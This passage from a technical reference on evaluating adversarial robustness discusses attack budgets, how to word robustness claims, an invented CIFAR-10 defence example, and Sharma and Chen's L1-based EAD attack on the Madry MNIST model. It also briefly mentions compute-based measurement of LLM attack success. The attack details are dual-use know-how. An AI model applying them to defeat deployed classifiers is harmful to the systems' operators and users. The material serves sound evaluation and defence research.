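More recent guidance puts more emphasis on computation. *Adversarial Frontiers* counts forward and backward passes, as the form does, and builds attack ensembles for a chosen number of them. Its $\ell_2$ ensemble used 4,000 passes, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. On 12 of 13 defences, the ensemble came at least as close as AutoAttack to the best result from a large pool of attacks. The paper also found that 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the $\ell_2$ ranking when the budget differed from RobustBench's, which is a good reason to attach the curve.

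For language models, *Risk Under Pressure* plots attack success against computation and reports how much computation an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate. If the attack doesn't reach that rate within the limit, the paper records the required computation as infinite. Readers therefore need to know the limit, since a longer run might give a finite value.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks and defences, offers a common terminology for later standards and practice guides. The terminology helps with naming an attack but doesn't replace a formula for its perturbation set.

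The lines for the centre of each budget, the permitted orders and the overall bound are original to this reference, as is the requirement to report the components, the ensemble, the composition and the original set side by side. The membership check is adapted from the separate script that Zhang and colleagues used after their bug.

Releasing the altered images matters because few people repeat an evaluation. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) expects even fewer independent checks for language models, because running and attacking them costs so much. Checking a saved image takes one forward pass, while repeating the new attack takes thousands.

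### Matching the sentence to the evidence

| Sentence | Evidence it needs | Does the invented evaluation support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "The earlier figure was too high" | Failures inside the original set, on images that the earlier attack did not break | Yes |
| "The defence does not cover this change" | Failures outside the original set | Yes |
| "The composite attack is stronger" | More failures than a rival attack finds in the same set with the same computation | No |

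To support the first sentence, the evaluator has to find perturbations inside the original set that break some of the 540 images the earlier attack did not break. The accuracy of 54.0% already counts the other 460 of the 1,000 images as failures. The new noise attack broke the same 460 and 50 more, so robust accuracy over the noise ball is at most 49.0% on these images. If they are a random sample, the earlier attack missed failures on roughly 3.8% to 6.5% of all such images, at 95% confidence.

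Carlini and colleagues say that if a defence claimed 99% accuracy and later work reduced it to 80%, other papers should quote 80%, because "the original result is wrong". Later papers on the invented defence should likewise quote 49.0% for noise of up to 8/255, and should quote 28.0% only if they also state the rotation and brightness budgets.

The second sentence should name the change and its limits, for example "the defence does not withstand a rotation of up to 10 degrees followed by a brightness shift of up to 0.1 and noise of up to 8/255". The results support this well, since the defence withstood all three separate attacks on 180 images but failed on the same images under the composition. The developers claimed nothing about such images, so these failures don't show an error in their paper.

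The third sentence fails because the composition searched a larger set than the ensemble, even though both used almost the same computation. To support the sentence, the evaluator could keep the composition's total change within 8/255 and compare the result with the noise attack at 2,000 passes. Alternatively, the evaluator could compare the composition with another attack that searches the full set in the same 2,105 passes, for example by adjusting the angle, shift and noise jointly.

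### Sharma and Chen's attack on an MNIST model

A well-known attack from 2017 shows why the wording of a robustness claim matters. Mądry and colleagues had reported 89.3% accuracy on MNIST under their strongest attack, which could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They left broader notions of similarity to future research. They also invited others to attack the model in a public competition. Its page, *mnist challenge*, specifies the same limit of 0.3 and transfer attacks, which attackers develop on other models because the defended model's parameters are secret.

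Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the limit of 0.3. Their attack, EAD, looks for a change that fools a model while keeping this penalty small:

$$\beta\,\|x'-x\|_1+\|x'-x\|_2^2$$

The $\ell_1$ term favours changing few pixels, and each of those may change a great deal. EAD is a single optimisation, not a composite attack, but it raises the same question about the perturbation set. Sharma and Chen ran it on three undefended networks and tested whether the altered digits also fooled the defended one. A confidence setting controls how firmly the undefended networks must give the wrong answer. These are results for 1,000 digits, with average sizes over the successful ones:

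| Attack | Success rate | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.27 | 0.8 |
| EAD, confidence 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.64 | 0.80 |
| EAD, confidence 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.19 | 0.97 |
| EAD, confidence 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.84 | 1.00 |

The largest pixel change averages at least 0.8 in every row, far above the 0.3 limit, so these results don't show that 89.3% was too high. The weakest attack in the paper, which used the Carlini–Wagner method on a single undefended network, fooled the defended model on 18 digits with an average largest change of 0.156. At least nine of those 18 were within the limit, since ten changes above 0.3 would push the average above 0.16. But 89.3% accuracy already allows for 107 failures in 1,000, and the model misclassifies about 12 in 1,000 digits without any attack.

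The results justify the claim that the model does not withstand large changes to a small number of pixels. EAD's success doesn't depend on its $\ell_1$ term alone, because ordinary PGD did just as well once its budget rose to 0.8.

Whether EAD is the stronger attack depends on the set of allowed perturbations. At an average $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.8, PGD fooled the model on 99.9% of digits and EAD on 39.9%. But EAD reached 94.5% with perturbations less than a third the $\ell_2$ size of PGD's. EAD also ran many more iterations, nine rounds of 1,000 compared with PGD's 40 steps. Sharma and Chen argue that EAD's digits look less distorted and print examples, but they did not test this with human viewers.

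Mądry and colleagues also made a looser claim, that the MNIST model keeps "quite good accuracy" under $\ell_2$ changes of up to 4.5. Sharma and Chen's results do bear on this one. EAD with confidence 10 succeeded on 399 digits with an average $\ell_2$ size of 2.636. At most 233 of them can have exceeded 4.5, because

$$\frac{399\times 2.636}{4.5}\approx 233.7$$

At least 166 digits therefore failed within the limit, so accuracy at that limit was at most 83.4%. The true accuracy may be much lower. Measuring each saved digit would give a tighter bound than the averages do.

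Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) later found, in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, that the model was highly susceptible to $\ell_2$ changes. Tramèr and Boneh found that $\ell_\infty$ training on MNIST masks the gradients that $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks rely on, which explains why the early $\ell_2$ results looked so good. The looser $\ell_2$ claim was therefore too optimistic. Tramèr and Boneh saw no sign of gradient masking for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and Gilmer and colleagues reported in July 2018 that nobody had yet broken the defence within its $\ell_\infty$ limit.

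Converting between norms can also make a claim look broader than it is. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) calculates that an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 on MNIST's 784 pixels implies a maximum $\ell_2$ size of 8.4. Robustness within that $\ell_\infty$ budget does not imply robustness to every change with an $\ell_2$ size below 8.4.

### The dispute over attacks outside the stated set

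Carlini and colleagues cite Sharma and Chen's work as useful research that deliberately steps outside the original threat model, and so does not break the defence. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) agrees that fair attackers must keep to the stated threat model, but its example threat model also specifies gradient-based attacks. Carlini and colleagues say a threat model must not restrict the attacker's method. On their view, developers may exclude changes larger than 0.3, but they can't dismiss a change of 0.2 on the grounds that an unusual search found it.

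Sharma and Chen call the limit of 0.3 "an unrealistic constraint on the attacker". They also retrained the model with larger limits and found that 0.3 was the largest that worked. At 0.4 and above, accuracy fell to about 11% even on unaltered digits. The limit therefore matched what the training method could achieve, which is little evidence of what attackers would do.

Gilmer and colleagues make this case. They looked for a real system where attackers would need to make changes that nobody can see, and found no compelling example. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter, but can crop the video obviously because viewers will put up with it.

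The MNIST defence was tested under a different rule, which allowed any change that left the digit clearly readable. An attack that altered only background pixels reduced accuracy to 0%. Another attack, which used no knowledge of the model, drew a line across the digit at random and needed a median of six attempts to cause an error. The background changes were so large that a norm ball containing them would also contain images of other digits, so better defences against small noise would be unlikely to help.

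A defence can also be robust within the $\ell_\infty$ limit for reasons that have little to do with recognising digits. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) rounded each pixel to black or white before passing the image to an ordinary network, and got robustness similar to that of Mądry and colleagues' model. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so changing one by 0.3 seldom moves it across the midpoint.

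A figure can be correct and still be of little use to a buyer, as these objections show. When developers state a precise set of perturbations, others should test their claim on that set, but rotations or background changes are fair counterexamples if the developers call a model "robust" without naming a set. Failures inside the norm ball matter to both sides because, according to Carlini and colleagues, a model that fails there will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too.

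For a buyer, the choice of set can change which model is better. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a defended model was worth using only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of its inputs, because it was less accurate on ordinary images. The same calculation works for the invented CIFAR-10 defence. Suppose an undefended model gets 95% of ordinary images right and none of the attacked ones. If a share $q$ of images comes from attackers, the defence is better when

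$$0.87(1-q)+a\,q>0.95(1-q)$$

where $a$ is its accuracy under attack. With noise alone, $a$ is 49%, and the defence is better once $q$ exceeds 14%. If attackers can also rotate and brighten the images, $a$ is 28%, and $q$ has to exceed 22%. A buyer who expects attacks on 18% of images would choose the defended model in the first case and the undefended one in the second.
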